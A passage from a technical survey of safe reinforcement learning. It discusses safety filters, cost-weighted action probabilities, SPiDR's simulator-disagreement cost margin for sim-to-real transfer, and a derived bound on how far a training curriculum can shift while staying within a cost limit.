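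These figures need independent confirmation. In the merging task, the unfiltered car's minimum distances at three levels of change were 12.31, 19.92 and 25.41, and its collision rates at the same levels were 0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254. The repeated digits suggest a copying error in at least one table. The experiments also didn't compare the adjustable threshold with a fixed one, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from adjusting it.

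The filter's effect on reward is unknown, because the paper reports no measured returns. It gives a theoretical bound of ηΔ/(1 − γ) on the lost reward, where η is the highest probability of an intervention at any step and Δ is the most that a replacement changes that step's reward. With η = 0.05, Δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 5. The proof counts only the reward lost at the step of each intervention, but an intervention can also reduce later rewards. For example, a car that brakes instead of merging may miss its exit and lose reward long afterwards.

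The experiment gives no evidence about learning speed either. Tomashevskiy used the same trained network with and without the filter, so the filter did not protect the agent during training.

A softer correction makes costly actions less likely without forbidding them. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) applies one to a model that adapts to new tasks from its record of past episodes, without changing its weights. The correction multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λĉ), where ĉ is the action's predicted immediate cost, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 1 and 0, λ = 2 reduces the probability of the costly one from 50% to 12%.

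The multiplier λ starts at zero and rises after each episode that exceeds the limit, so the agent has no extra protection in its first episode. The correction lowered average cost in all five simulated environments and lowered average final reward in four of them. Kwon and colleagues state that it does not guarantee the agent meets the limit.

### Training in simulation with a margin

A filter needs its model at every step of deployment. A developer can instead use a model only for training, by letting a fast learner crash freely in a simulator and then transferring the finished policy to the real system. The policy has to be safe despite the differences between the simulator and the real system.

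Developers often use domain randomization, which means training in many versions of the simulator that differ in properties such as mass and friction. The constraint then limits the average cost over these versions. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) shows that the resulting policy can be unsafe even when every version closely matches the real system.

Their example has a state in which the agent earns reward but also incurs cost. Suppose a bold action leads there with probability 0.6 in every simulator, and a cautious one with probability 0.5. In reality, both probabilities are 0.1 higher. If the cost limit corresponds to a probability of 0.6, the agent learns to take the bold action every time. It then exceeds the limit in reality, where the bold action's probability is 0.7, whereas the cautious action would have stayed within it at 0.6.

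SPiDR adds a margin to the cost of each step. Suppose the simulator's prediction of the next state is off by at most D, and expected future cost changes by at most $L_C$ per unit of distance between states. Then one step's error can make the simulator underestimate future cost by at most $\gamma L_C D$. Adding this amount to the ordinary cost at every step makes the total in simulation at least as high as the expected cost in reality, so a policy that meets the limit with the added cost also meets it on the real system. The margin in the paper is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is more conservative than this argument requires.

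Finding D requires data from the real system, so the practical algorithm estimates the margin from disagreement between several versions of the simulator. It calculates the variance of their predictions of the next state and adds λ times that variance to the cost. For example, if three versions predict that a car will be at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres, the variance is about 0.0067, and λ = 45 adds 0.3 to the cost of that step. If all three predict the same position, nothing is added.

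The developer can leave the rest of the training procedure unchanged. The extra simulations added little computing time with up to 32 versions. Eight versions were enough for safety in the three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number. Training took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

SPiDR's policies met the cost limit on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. Policies from ordinary domain randomization greatly exceeded it, although they had met it in simulation. Each policy had five trials on the car and ten on the robot.

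The margin did not reduce reward much. On the race car, SPiDR achieved higher reward than ordinary domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the goal. On the four-legged robot, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to reality.

Simpler precautions failed on the race car. Lowering the cost limit in simulation reduced the cost on the real car, but not by enough. Even a limit of zero failed, because the learner could not find a zero-cost policy. A lower limit also applies the same caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR concentrates it where the simulators disagree. In a separate test between two simulators, widening the range of throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make ordinary domain randomization safe either.

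The safety theorem covers the ideal margin, which is based on the true error D. For the practical margin, As and colleagues prove only that disagreement bounds the error up to a constant factor and some additional terms. One of these terms represents mismatch that remains however many simulators the developer uses. Like the neural networks in an ensemble, the simulators may all make the same mistake, such as leaving out tyre slip.

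The developer also has to choose λ. As and colleagues recommend starting on the real system with a large value and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The developer has to judge from knowledge of the simulator whether the starting value is large enough to make the first deployment safe. Each reduction reduces the safety margin, and with only five or ten trials per policy, a value that is slightly too low could look acceptable by chance.

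SPiDR's policy stops learning after the transfer. As and colleagues suggest adding safe exploration on the real system. A policy trained with SPiDR could serve as the safe prior policy that an algorithm such as SOOPER needs.

### Why a curriculum can break a guarantee

Koprulu and colleagues leave to future work the combination of SCG with a learner that has its own safety guarantee.

The learner's guarantee bounds average cost for one distribution of tasks, so it may not hold when the curriculum changes that distribution. The same policy can then exceed the cost limit, for example when the curriculum adds goals that are further away and incur more cost.

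A learner that keeps a set of plausible models could check the new tasks before running them, if its models cover them. It would still need an initial policy that is safe on the new tasks. The current policy is the obvious candidate, provided the curriculum doesn't change the tasks too much.

### How far the curriculum can move

The following condition is a derivation made here, not a published theorem. It applies to a fixed policy π with expected cost $V_c^{\pi}(x)$ in context x. Assume that this cost changes by at most L per unit of distance between contexts:

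$$|V_c^{\pi}(x)-V_c^{\pi}(y)|\le L\,\|x-y\|$$

Let ϱ be the current distribution and ϱ′ the next one, at a Wasserstein distance of e. By the definition of that distance, one can pair the contexts of ϱ with those of ϱ′ so that the root-mean-square distance within pairs is e. The ordinary average distance is then at most e. Within each pair, cost differs by at most L times the distance, so averaging over the pairs gives

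$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\varrho'}\big[V_c^{\pi}(x)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\varrho}\big[V_c^{\pi}(x)\big]+L\,e$$

The policy is therefore still within the limit after the move if

$$e\;\le\;\frac{d-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\varrho}\big[V_c^{\pi}(x)\big]}{L}$$

The numerator is the slack.

Suppose L is 2 per metre and the slack is 0.2. The curriculum can then move up to 0.1 metres per step. If the target distribution is 3 metres away, the curriculum needs at least 30 steps, and learning has to restore the slack to 0.2 after each one. The table shows how the number of steps depends on the slack.

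| Slack before each step | Longest step | Fewest steps to cover 3 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 cm | 30 |
| 0.1 | 5 cm | 60 |
| 0.02 | 1 cm | 300 |
| 0 | None | Cannot move |

A full-length step may use up all the slack, but the learner needs some of it to explore safely in the new tasks. With a slack of 0.2, moving the curriculum by only 5 centimetres per step would leave at least 0.1 for exploration but require 60 steps. Learning may also fail to restore the slack. If even the safest policy for the target tasks is only 0.02 below the limit, the last steps can be at most one centimetre long.

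The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a longer move may also be safe. SCG's published experiments had a cost limit of zero, so there was no slack and the condition would have allowed no move. Yet SCG's curriculum reached the target tasks, and its final policies had zero median cost. In a hazard-free corridor, a good policy's cost stays at zero as the goal moves, so L is zero in that region and the length of the move doesn't matter. The agent can rely on this only if it knows where such regions are before it trains in them.

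L can be very large near the edge of a hazard. If moving a goal by 2 centimetres makes the policy enter a hazard with a cost of 0.25, L is at least 12.5 per metre, and a slack of 0.2 allows a step of at most 1.6 centimetres. L also changes whenever the policy does. As with the smoothness bound in SafeOpt, someone has to supply a value of L that holds for tasks the agent has never tried.

### What the extra checks would cost

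The agent also has to measure the slack before every move. To be 95% confident that all 30 measurements are valid, it needs about 99.83% confidence in each. If the cost of an episode is between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 1,280 test episodes to bound average cost to within 0.05. Over 30 moves, that comes to about 38,400 episodes on top of those used for learning.

SCG runs only 20 or 40 episodes per round. At the same confidence, 40 episodes leave a margin of error of 0.28, which is larger than the slack in the example. A learner with a reliable model of the environment might need far fewer test episodes, because it could calculate an upper bound on cost from the model.

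SCG caps step size by limiting the distance from ϱ₊, the distribution built from recent successes, so the cap does not enforce the condition. SCG samples its training tasks from a different distribution, and a guarantee for that distribution does not cover ϱ₊. A combined algorithm would have to either measure the slack on ϱ₊ or limit the distance from the distribution on which it has already measured the slack.

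### Using a filter with a curriculum

A filter that checks every action does not depend on an average over tasks. The hazards in SCG's maze are the same in every task, so a perfect filter could keep the agent out of them throughout training. With such a filter, even CURROT, which places goals inside hazards, would cause no violations. But CURROT would still waste episodes on goals the agent could not reach, so choosing tasks as SCG does could speed up learning.

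The designer would need to know where the hazards are and how the agent moves. This is harder when the context also changes the dynamics, for example by giving a car a heavier load. If the car's braking strength ranges from 2.5 to 5 metres per second squared with the load, a single filter for all loads must start braking 20 metres from the wall, even when the car is empty and could stop in 10. A filter that adjusts to the load could let the empty car drive closer, but it would need a reliable measurement of the load before each trip.
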